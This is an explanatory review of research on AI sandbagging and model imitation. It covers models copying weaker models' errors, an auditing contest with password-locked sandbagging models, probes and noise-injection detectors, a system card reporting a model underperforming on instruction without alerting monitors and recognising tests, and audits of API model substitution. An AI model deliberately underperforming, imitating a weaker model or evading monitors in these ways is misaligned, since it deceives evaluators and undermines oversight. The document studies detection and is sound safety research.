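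GPT 5.4 seems to have imitated a generic weaker model rather than GPT-4o. This suggests that a prompt alone won't let one model pass as another when an investigator compares their answers item by item. Person-fit tests may be easier to fool, because a model could pass them by failing a believable set of items without copying any particular model.

By contrast, when Opus was asked to predict an older model's errors on the maths problems, it usually predicted success and then gave the right answer. On the factual questions, one prompt made Opus 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to fail on questions that its target had failed.

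Even when the imitator and its target both got a factual question wrong, they usually gave different answers. In 1,137 such cases, their answers matched exactly 17.2% of the time, or 32.4% if close and partial matches count.

A weaker model that reasons before answering is even harder to copy. Reasoning raised Claude 3 Haiku's maths accuracy from 37.6% to 84.8% and GPT-4o mini's from 42.4% to 93.6%. GPT 5.4 scored 74.4% without reasoning, so it couldn't reproduce all their right answers, let alone their mistakes.

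The experiment was small, and the rise from 24 to 52 was the clearest success among several prompts and pairs of models. Those figures cover only problems that GPT-4o got wrong. One reader pointed out that an imitator's errors on the problems its target got right matter too. If the prompt that gained 28 matches also made GPT 5.4 fail 28 more of the problems that GPT-4o solved, the total number of matching answers would be unchanged.

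### Closer probabilities but the same answers

The researcher also asked Qwen 3.5 27B to imitate another model from its own family. Because Qwen's weights are public, the researcher could compare the probabilities the two models gave each option, as well as their answers.

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to predict errors |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the target | 0.757 | 0.575 |
| Same answer as the target | 56.0% | 56.2% |
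| Same wrong answer, where the target was wrong | 29.0% | 29.4% |

The prompt mainly made Qwen less confident and hardly changed its answers, so the drop of about a quarter in KL divergence does not show successful imitation.

For example, suppose the target gives options A to D probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so it chooses B. The imitator gives them 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, so it chooses A, and the forward KL divergence is 1.31. If the imitator's probability for A falls to 0.7 and the others rise to 0.1 each, the divergence falls to 0.55, but the imitator still chooses A.

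To check this explanation, the researcher flattened Qwen's ordinary probabilities until their average confidence matched that under the imitation prompt. The flattening used no information about the target, yet it lowered the divergence to 0.576, almost exactly the value the prompt produced. An investigator who compares probabilities should therefore also check whether the model's preferred answers have changed.

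### Simulated classrooms

Studies of simulated pupils have more data, and their results also get worse with each level of imitation. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten open models simulate American school classes of up to 300 pupils at four ability levels. The models answered 631 multiple-choice maths questions from a national assessment, which publishes the share of real pupils who answered each one correctly.

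The simulated classes predicted fairly well which questions were hard. The correlation between the simulated and real shares was between 0.40 and 0.78 for individual models. Combining three of Google's Gemma models raised it to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three school grades. Asking the models directly what share of pupils would succeed gave correlations close to zero.

But a class average can be right even if no simulated pupil resembles a real one, because it shows how many pupils fail a question, not which ones. An investigator comparing two error profiles needs a match between individuals' errors.

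The simulations also predicted pupils' wrong answers poorly. The simulated class's most popular wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only about 31% to 47% of items, depending on the model. Acquaye and colleagues put chance at 25% for four-option items, but the comparison involves only the three wrong options, so chance should be 33%, or 25% for five-option items. The weakest results were therefore close to chance.

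Errors can look realistic one at a time and still form an unrealistic profile. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged 83.7% of 196 faulty programs by Claude Sonnet 4 to be human work, but Claude's errors were much less varied than the students'. The 83.7% figure would be more informative alongside the share of real students' programs that the annotators judged to be human.

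| Type of error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary error, such as stopping one step early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Several faults at once, or hard to classify | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The prompt asked for exactly one logical error per program, which probably explains some of the difference. Other models' programs were less like those of real students. Keramati and colleagues counted the structural changes needed to turn each program into the most similar student program. The average was 16 to 25 for Claude, depending on the prompt, and 81 to 101 for GPT-5.

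### Misconceptions that disappear

A pupil with a real misconception doesn't lose it just because someone says an answer is wrong. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested whether simulated pupils behave this way. They told seven models to play a pupil who had given a particular wrong answer, then gave three kinds of feedback: feedback on the misconception behind the answer, feedback on a different misconception, and a statement only that the answer was wrong.

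A faithful simulation should correct itself mainly after relevant feedback. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switches to the right answer after relevant, irrelevant and generic feedback, then:

selective flip score = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

The score is 1 if the model corrects itself only after relevant feedback and 0 if the content of the feedback makes no difference. These are some of the results for arithmetic.

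| Model | Relevant feedback | Irrelevant feedback | Generic feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models corrected themselves after almost any feedback. The prompt gave them the wrong answer but didn't describe the misconception behind it, so they may not always have had enough information to identify the relevant feedback. In another version, Do and colleagues first had the models explain the wrong answer. Several gave explanations that fitted the misconception well but still abandoned it after feedback.

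Real pupils might also correct some mistakes after hearing only that they were wrong, so a perfect score isn't necessarily realistic. Without a comparison with real pupils, it's hard to tell how much of the self-correction is unnatural.

Conversation seems to make imitation harder even when the prompt describes the misconception. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, collected cases in which a simulated pupil had shown knowledge it was supposed to lack, and tested whether repeating the teacher's question would cause the problem again. For GPT-5.3 on a subtraction task, the problem recurred in 61.7% of trials when the question came alone and in 70% to 90% when it came with the earlier conversation. These rates don't measure how common the problem is overall, because it had already occurred in every case tested.

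### Whether weaker models imitate better

Acquaye and colleagues concluded that models with weaker maths skills simulate pupils better, because the Gemma models simulated them well and some models stronger at maths did so poorly. But the model family may matter more than skill. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3-8B answered similar shares of the questions correctly, 83% and 81%, yet Gemma's correlations with real pupils' results were above 0.70 in every grade, while Llama's were only 0.42 to 0.44.

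Do and colleagues also found that models that were better at solving problems were worse at keeping a misconception. However, Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally showed less forbidden knowledge. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason made it show slightly more forbidden knowledge in conversations.

In *Learning to Make Mistakes*, Ross and Andreas (2025) also found that stronger models, when given a description of a misconception, were better at choosing the wrong answer that a pupil who held it would give.

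| Model | Solved the problem | Chose the answer that fits the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

These findings may differ because the models were given different information. The two studies that favour stronger models told them what the pupil misunderstood, while the two that favour weaker ones gave only an ability level or a wrong answer. A strong model is better at working out what follows from a stated misconception, but without one it may have little to go on except its own knowledge of the right answer. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

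### Predicting a pupil instead of playing one

In the most successful prompting method, from *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the model first summarises a pupil's earlier work. For each new question, it then predicts what the pupil understands and where they are likely to go wrong. Fixed rules turn this prediction into instructions, such as making one error at a particular step, and the model writes an answer that follows them.

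In one example, someone walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The correct average speed is 12 metres a minute, because the 600-metre trip takes 50 minutes. The method predicted that the pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real pupil also got the question wrong. When the same model only played the pupil, it gave the correct answer of 12.

The next table compares the method with role-play on two exams. Both approaches used the same model and had access to the pupil's record.

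| Exam and group of pupils | Real accuracy | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese primary maths, weakest third | 74% | 49% | 74% |
| Chinese primary maths, middle third | 85% | 49% | 84% |
| Chinese primary maths, strongest third | 93% | 49% | 92% |
| Brazilian science, weakest third | 22% | 78% | 15% |
| Brazilian science, middle third | 39% | 80% | 39% |
| Brazilian science, strongest third | 61% | 82% | 68% |

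Role-play produced nearly identical simulated pupils, who were too weak for one exam and too strong for the other. Most of the improvement came from the prediction step. When Jiang and colleagues removed it but kept the pupil's record, average accuracy on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% to 80%. Real pupils averaged 39%.

They also tested whether the method reproduced real errors in two sets of tutoring conversations. An error counted as reproduced if it matched the pupil's in type of knowledge, step and cause. When the real pupil made an error, the role-playing versions made none in 82% to 93% of cases. The best of them reproduced 17.2% of the errors in one set and 11.0% in the other, while the prediction method reproduced 31.5% and 56.5%.

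The second of those gains came partly from making more errors overall, which is the problem the reader raised about the GPT 5.4 experiment. The reported scores imply that only about 25% of the method's errors in that set matched a real one, compared with about 36% for the best role-playing version. In the other set, the share that matched hardly changed.

Training on real records can also help. For *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on many chess players' games and then specialised a copy for each of 30 players. The specialised models predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when told to play as that person. Maia2, an existing program that predicts moves from a player's skill level, was right 45% of the time. Most of the improvement over GPT-5.4 may therefore come from modelling how people at that level play, and a smaller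 part from modelling the individual. The comparison is rough because the programs differ in design, and the figures include good moves as well as mistakes.

### Why imitation falls short

One common explanation is that a model can't easily suppress its knowledge. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox and proposes specifying exactly what a simulated student knows, though it doesn't test the proposal on real teaching. Many of the same results could also arise because the model lacks information about which errors its target makes, or because it avoids giving wrong answers.

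The best explanation for why GPT 5.4 couldn't imitate a particular model is that it didn't know enough about the target. It was willing to make more mistakes, and its matches with GPT-4o doubled, so the main obstacle was neither unwillingness nor an inability to suppress right answers. But the target's name hardly affected its answers. It could recall GPT-4o's published test scores, but those don't show how GPT-4o answered individual questions.

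Models also have trouble predicting their own errors. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* measured how often a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right. Models did this 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 67%. Without examples of another model's errors, predicting them is unlikely to be easier.

The evidence that a model's own knowledge interferes with the imitation is better for simulated pupils. In Ross and Andreas' experiment, GPT-4.1 was given a description of the misconception but still failed to give the matching answer about a third of the time. Some descriptions may have been too vague to point to a single answer, but that wouldn't explain why models in Do and colleagues' study stopped applying misconceptions they had just explained. The interference can be reduced, however, since Jiang and colleagues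 got much better imitations from the same model by having it predict the error first.

Unwillingness is the hardest explanation to assess. Opus gave right answers on the maths problems even when asked to imitate a weaker model, and it declined to state the published scores of older Anthropic models. But it did imitate some failures on factual questions, so it wasn't refusing the role altogether. On maths, it may have overestimated the model it was imitating.

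A better test would ask the imitator to predict which option the target chose on each item and, separately, to answer the item as the target. If its predictions were accurate but its imitations were poor, the problem would be suppression or unwillingness. If both were poor, the researcher could show it some of the target's past mistakes and test it on new items. If both then improved, that would suggest the imitator had lacked information about the target.

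## Models trained to imitate a weaker model

A prompt gave GPT 5.4 too little information to copy GPT-4o's mistakes. Training can supply that information, because the imitator learns from many of the weaker model's outputs. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration of sandbagging, showed that a prompt can make language models underperform specifically on tests of dangerous abilities, and that training can make a model hide particular abilities until it is given a password.

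### A blind contest

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a contest between two teams to test whether evaluators could catch such models. One team prepared five models, and the other had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic.

The sandbagging models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, they had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, to show that they still had the ability. Honest models could score no more than five points below the models they were made from. The first team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, so the investigators couldn't treat every oddity as a sign of sandbagging.

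The investigators could read the models' answers, change their prompts and examine their internal activity. They could also compare each model with a reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they knew to be weak but honest. They had 160 person-hours for this phase and another 80 for a second phase, in which they could also train the models.

To win, they had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50%. A referee also had to rate their evidence at least four out of seven for clarity. The table shows the probabilities they gave.

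| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on several tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a disguised copy of the reference model | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five models honest would have been correct for three of them. In their first report, they named Cedar as the only model that anyone should deploy.

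The probabilities may overstate the investigators' confidence, since the rules rewarded figures above 90%. But the errors went in both directions, so a stricter or looser threshold wouldn't have fixed them.

### Why reading the answers failed

Both teams had practised on five simpler models, two of which were sandbagging. One of those two had been trained on code that a model wrote when told to fail. The investigators caught it, putting the probability that it was sandbagging at 91%, because some of its errors looked deliberate, such as dropping the last row of a table for no reason and rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two.

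The other model had learned from weaker models' real mistakes, and the investigators thought it only 49% likely that it was faking weakness. Some of its answers were strange, such as its claim that ice is a mixture of gases, but the investigators couldn't rule out that these were honest mistakes.

In the final contest, both sandbagging models had learned from a real weaker model. The investigators found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers. Oak often sent malformed requests to its software tools, but the reference model made similar mistakes.

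Reading the answers also led the investigators to suspect honest models. They used an AI agent to search the answers for signs of sandbagging, and it flagged Baobab's 49.9% on a science test as a possible attempt to look average. The model Baobab came from had scored about 42% on that test, so Baobab had improved.

Changing the system prompt was no more reliable. The investigators tried 16 prompts, including a psalm and instructions to do badly, because they thought only a sandbagging model would improve with an irrelevant prompt. Some honest models improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and Cedar improved less on average than the reference model.

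### Whether the contest tested error profiles

Taylor and colleagues report total scores, findings from reading the answers, and one worked example, but no formal item-by-item comparison between the sandbagging models and the weaker model they imitated. The contest therefore shows that imitation can fool people and AI agents who read the answers, but not that it can fool a statistical test of error profiles.

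The total scores suggest that the imitation was far from exact.

| Test | Cedar | Cedar with password | Reference model | Yew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75% | 90% | 61% | 63% |
| Coding (BigCodeBench) | 44% | 48% | 39% | 40% |
| Hacking (Intercode CTF) | 31% | 58% | 21% | 18% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 37% | 45% | 30% | 26% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 97% | 68% |

Yew computes the same thing as the reference model, so the differences between their scores show how much results vary between runs. Their scores differ by 1 to 4 points on the first four tests. Yew's tic-tac-toe score is lower because it ran slowly and often hit the time limit. Cedar's scores differ from the reference model's by 5 to 14 points on the first four tests and by 38 points on tic-tac-toe.

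On the reasoning test, Cedar and the reference model must have differed in correctness on at least 14% of items. Their error consistency therefore can't have been higher than about 0.69, even if Cedar failed only items that the reference model also failed.

The worked example also isn't an exact match. The models had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, and the right answer was 11. Cedar answered 8 and the reference model answered 6. Their reasoning looked similar and both were wrong, but comparing their wrong answers would have shown a mismatch.

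An item-by-item comparison might have helped most with Yew. Its answers should have matched the reference model's about as closely as two runs of the reference model matched each other. Taylor and colleagues point out that investigators could have taken such a match as a sign either that Yew was the reference model or that Yew was sandbagging by imitating that model. The first explanation seems more likely for a near-perfect match, given how far Cedar was from one.

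The comparison would have been harder to interpret for Cedar. Cedar started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which comes from the same developer as the reference model, so the two might share many mistakes anyway. The investigators would have needed other honest models of similar ability as controls, but the rules barred them from comparing the five models with one another. A person-fit test might also have missed Cedar, because a model that has learned a weaker model's real mistakes may fail a believable set of items.

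The rules also prohibited the investigators from tracing the five models to their public originals. Outside the contest, a fingerprint based on style or preferences might have linked Cedar to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar scored 75% on the reasoning test and Llama scored 89%, a gap that would have been a strong reason to look further. This approach would not help with a new commercial model with no public original.

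The teams published the sandbagging models and a selection of the transcripts, so other researchers could still test how closely the error profiles match.

### One correct demonstration

Training was the most successful method. For each test, the investigators took one question that the suspect model usually got wrong and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, had answered correctly. They trained the suspect model on Opus 4's answer many times, then gave it the whole test again. The table shows some of the results.

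| Model and test | Before training | After training | With password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, hacking | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Cedar, science | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Oak, hacking | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab (honest), science | 55% | 65% | – |
| Reference model (honest), reasoning | 61% | 71% | – |
| Maple (honest), tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | – |

A single demonstration restored at least the full password-unlocked score wherever a model was sandbagging. It also raised some honest models' scores by ten points or more, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Tic-tac-toe was especially misleading because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

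The size of a model's improvement was also a poor guide to how much ability it had been hiding. Oak gained 36 points on the hacking test, but the password raised its score by only 13. Some of the gains could be due to chance, because the researchers saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that scored highest.

The investigators ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test, the only one on which it sandbagged, so its result comes from after the contest. They had trained it on other tests and seen no improvement on hacking, so they dropped their correct suspicion. But a demonstration from the science test raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points. Training on one task can therefore expose a model that underperforms broadly, but it can miss one that hides a single ability.

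An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to decide whether it was sandbagging, because training it before the test addresses both deliberate and unintentional underperformance. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because sandbagging could be a sign of other deception. It also notes that outside testers often can't train the models they examine, and that correct demonstrations may not exist for open-ended tasks.

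Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to perform well whenever it appears to be in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Their models didn't use this strategy, so the contest doesn't show whether one demonstration would work against it.

### Probes of internal activity

The investigators also trained probes on the models' internal activity, recorded while each model processed statements in the role of an honest or a dishonest character. If sandbagging resembles dishonesty inside the model, the probe's score should rise when the model sandbags.

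The probe worked for Cedar. Its deception scores were high on many tests and fell when the researchers supplied the password. The difference remained when they controlled for whether the answers were right, so the probe was not just detecting mistakes. On tic-tac-toe, however, its deception scores were higher when Cedar played well than when Cedar blundered.

The probes worked poorly on other models. Double negatives triggered them in Baobab, an honest model. They also gave Maple a high score, but only because the investigators' baseline was a small set of ordinary conversations, and a larger set fixed the problem. In Oak, the probes failed to distinguish sandbagging from normal behaviour.

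The investigators saw the warning about Cedar but didn't trust it enough to act on it. The same tool was giving false alarms elsewhere, so they had no clear way to tell which result to believe.

### Adding noise to the weights

Another method is to make small random changes to a model's weights. A model that isn't sandbagging should get worse as the changes get larger, but a sandbagging model might improve at first if the noise disrupts whatever makes it underperform before damaging its underlying ability.

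In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across several kinds of model and sandbagging, and concluded that it was a reliable sign of sandbagging. In one setting, noise restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights that was underperforming without being told to.

The method did less well on Cedar and Oak, which Taylor and colleagues tested after the contest using a modified form of noise. They measured the effect with an improvement ratio:

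improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level / average accuracy without noise

The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were not. For models that sandbagged because of a prompt, it was typically about 2. Sandbagging trained into the weights may be harder for noise to disrupt than sandbagging that depends on a prompt, though Taylor and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

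The ratio also tends to be above 1 by chance, because it uses the best of many attempts. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%, and an evaluator gives it a 100-question test 20 times with noise that has no effect. The best score would be about 59% on average, for a ratio of about 1.19. An evaluator should therefore compare the suspect with honest models tested the same number of times.

Even a real improvement may not indicate sandbagging. Models that had fallen further below their original version's score had higher improvement ratios, and this relationship was similar with and without the password. The noise seemed to reveal any kind of underperformance, including accidental damage from the first team's training.

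### Trained failure and chosen failure

The contest is limited evidence of how often any of these methods would work. The final round had only two sandbagging models, both made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and one team of investigators working under time pressure. The other team had also designed the honest models to cause false alarms.

A more basic limitation is that the sandbagging models were trained to answer like a weaker model in certain conditions, so they never had to decide whether to hide an ability or work out how to do it convincingly. They are a reasonable stand-in for a model that a developer deliberately trains to deceive evaluators, but less so for one that decides to underperform to protect its own goals.

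Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, argue that this could have made the contest either harder or easier than a real case. A model that had to plan its failures, as Cedar and Oak did not, might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, but it might also resist attempts to restore its performance. They also note that a password-locked model has the same basic structure as an honest model that happens to do better with a different prompt, which may explain why the investigators found the two so hard to tell apart.

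### Sandbagging checks on GPT-6 Astra

Developers face the same problem with their most capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes tests in which OpenAI prompted Astra to underperform. Astra did so without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging.

OpenAI's monitors are AI models that read Astra's written reasoning, its actions, or both. OpenAI acknowledges that it would be difficult to tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability from actions alone. Reading the reasoning can help, but Astra often writes less of it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and has more control over what it writes. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6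 Sol. In one example, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered an unrelated history question correctly.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs for a difficult task inside unrelated text. Lacking this ability would limit a model that has to work out which questions to fail, but not one that learned a weaker model's mistakes in training.

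Astra also often recognises tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings and 50.6% at the highest. A model that can recognise a test can underperform on it and work normally elsewhere, though these figures don't mean that Astra was sandbagging.

The monitors don't compare Astra's errors with those of weaker models or with its own earlier answers. This comparison would need only the answers, so it could still work when the written reasoning is short or misleading. OpenAI could test it on the answers Astra gave when told to underperform, alongside its normal answers to the same questions.

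## Checking which model a commercial service runs

Comparing a model's errors with its earlier answers only makes sense if the same model produced both. Customers of a commercial service often have to trust the provider about that.

A provider can save money by sending some or all requests to a cheaper model under the same name. It can also compress the model, add a system prompt, change the software that runs it, or update it without telling anyone. Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies in 2025. The faults went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

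Audits tend to conflate three findings: that a service's outputs differ from a reference, that its weights differ, and that the provider misled its customers. Each kind of change to a service produces a different combination of these findings.

| Change | Outputs differ | Weights differ | Customers misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper substitute | Usually | Yes | Yes, unless the terms allow it |
| Compression | Often slightly | Yes | Depends on what the provider disclosed |
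| Added system prompt | Usually | No | Depends on what the provider disclosed |
| Different serving software | Often slightly | No | Rarely |
| Unannounced update | Usually | Usually | Yes, if the provider promised a fixed version |

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a method that sends the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the model running on the developer's published weights. A two-sample test then checks whether both sets of replies could have come from the same probability distribution.

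The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar replies are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Gao and colleagues measured the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where they have the same token or character.

MMD = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

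Suppose every reply is one word, and two replies have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference model outputs "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the service outputs each half the time. Two replies from the reference model match with probability 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be 0 if the model and the service had the same probabilities.

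A small sample rarely gives an MMD of exactly 0, even for identical models. The tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models altered by compression or watermarking, meaning it detected a typical one about three times in four. Replacing the whole model was easier to detect, except when both models came from the Llama family.

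Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies in summer 2024. Many providers store weights at 16-bit precision, so the researchers accepted an endpoint if it matched either the full-precision or the 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints matched neither. (One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. They didn't share the work with any provider before publishing it.)

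All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed the check. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its replies also looked less varied than the reference model's, which a lower temperature would cause, so Perplexity may not have served a different model.

### Audits of resellers and aggregators

Later audits covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to commercial models without documenting where they get it. The study found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 third-party services, called "relays" in the paper.

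*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes over time. Bruckner used one-word answers to compare providers that served the same model through OpenRouter.

| Audit | Period | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 31 Llama endpoints | 11 differed from Meta's weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 2025, over four months | 189 endpoints | 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints |
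| Zhang and colleagues | September to December 2025 | 24 endpoints at three resellers | 11 failed a fingerprint check |
| Bruckner | July 2026 | 34 pairs of providers with the same model | 10 pairs diverged strongly |
| Wu and colleagues | 2026 | 20 relays | 9 differed in accuracy from the official service |

These rates don't show a trend, because the audits measured different things and none of them sampled providers at random.

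Some of the 11 failures that Zhang and colleagues found are unlikely to be fraud. One reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and another's GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, but a reseller gains nothing by supplying a more expensive model than the customer paid for. The fingerprint method may have confused closely related models.

Bruckner's ten pairs diverged by more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models, a fairly low bar. One of the ten compared GPT-4 from OpenAI with GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure. Their divergence was 0.392, not far below the typical figure for two different models. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models openly, so a secret substitute seems unlikely in that case.

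For each of two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions that the official model answered reliably and cheaper models often failed. They asked each question five times and compared each relay's accuracy with the official service's. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official service differed from it on at least one model, as did two of the ten others. With so few relays, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints.

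### Different outputs from the same weights

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors models for changes. In a controlled test where only the software running a model changed, the system detected the change at its next check. It also flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Without that confirmation, an outsider could have mistaken the switch for a new model.

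Settings can have a similar effect. *API-TAIL* tested 26 endpoints that its developer, TokenRhythm Technologies, considered honest. Their providers use different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeating words, often without documenting them. TokenRhythm found that the model developer's own endpoint passed only when the test allowed for such penalties. A test with a single reference configuration could therefore fail a developer that is serving its own model.

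Wu and colleagues found input token counts that may indicate hidden system prompts. For one question, OpenAI's own service counted 36 input tokens, while three relays each reported about 4,400. A long system prompt would explain the difference, but so would false accounting. One relay whose balance the researchers could check charged for the extra tokens.

### Setting the threshold

To tell a real difference from ordinary variation, the tester has to measure the same endpoint repeatedly. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent identical requests for rankings to one endpoint. Agreement between the replies was 0.805 within a single day and 0.800 across days, so the passage of a day made almost no difference. A tester who had only the figure across days might have concluded that the model had changed.

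Suppose a tester compares the reference with itself 99 times, at different hours and on different days, and flags a service only if the service's distance from the reference exceeds all 99 results. If the service varies no more than the reference does, the chance of a false alarm is about one in 100. The measurements need to include busy periods, because heavy traffic increased disagreement more than eightfold when Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server.

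Chauvin and colleagues set each endpoint's threshold for detecting a change from its own history. Every hour they recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in a reply, then compared each 24-reading window with the next. They reported a change only if the shift was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This limits false alarms from unstable endpoints, but can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

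Comparing an endpoint with its past behavior shows only whether it has changed. To decide whether it differs from the advertised model, the tester must also allow for legitimate differences between providers, which makes substitutes harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) set its threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of each model. With the same allowance and 200 requests, TokenRhythm's version of the MMD test never detected a service that replaced 10% of its replies.

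TokenRhythm's method calculates how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. It then chooses a single temperature for the whole batch that brings the average surprise close to what the model should produce. This removes most of the effect of settings that alter every reply. Replies from a model substituted only occasionally still stand out, so the method counts the replies whose surprise is more than three standard deviations above the expected value.

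With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution by the main substitutes tested in 33% to 100% of simulated audits, depending on the model and settings. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Detection could also depend on who hosted the substitute. With typical user settings, the method detected an older Qwen model 69% of the time from one host and never from another.

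Repeated measurements also show whether a problem persists. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days. Nine differed from the official service both times, five only the first time and two only the second. Some of these changes could be noise, because the official Astra service scored between 95.2% and 99.2% across collections. But the gap between one relay and the official Astra service fell from 18.4 percentage points to 0.8, which is probably too large a change to be explained by noise alone.

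### What the wrong answers add

A distance between two sets of replies, such as MMD, doesn't show whether either set is worse. On coding problems, Gao and colleagues found that differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints. A customer who cares about performance therefore needs to test the service on questions with known answers.

Accuracy tests can reveal poor performance that a fingerprint misses. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint, but scored about 37% on medical questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning turned off or reduced. A tester could check this by giving the same questions to Google's service with reasoning off. If Google's service then chose the same wrong options as the resellers' versions,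 this explanation would have much stronger support.

Accuracy can also cast doubt on a fingerprint match. The fingerprints of two resellers' versions of GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet both versions scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult maths exam. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.3% on that exam. The matches were therefore probably wrong, unless the resellers sent only some requests to the smaller model.

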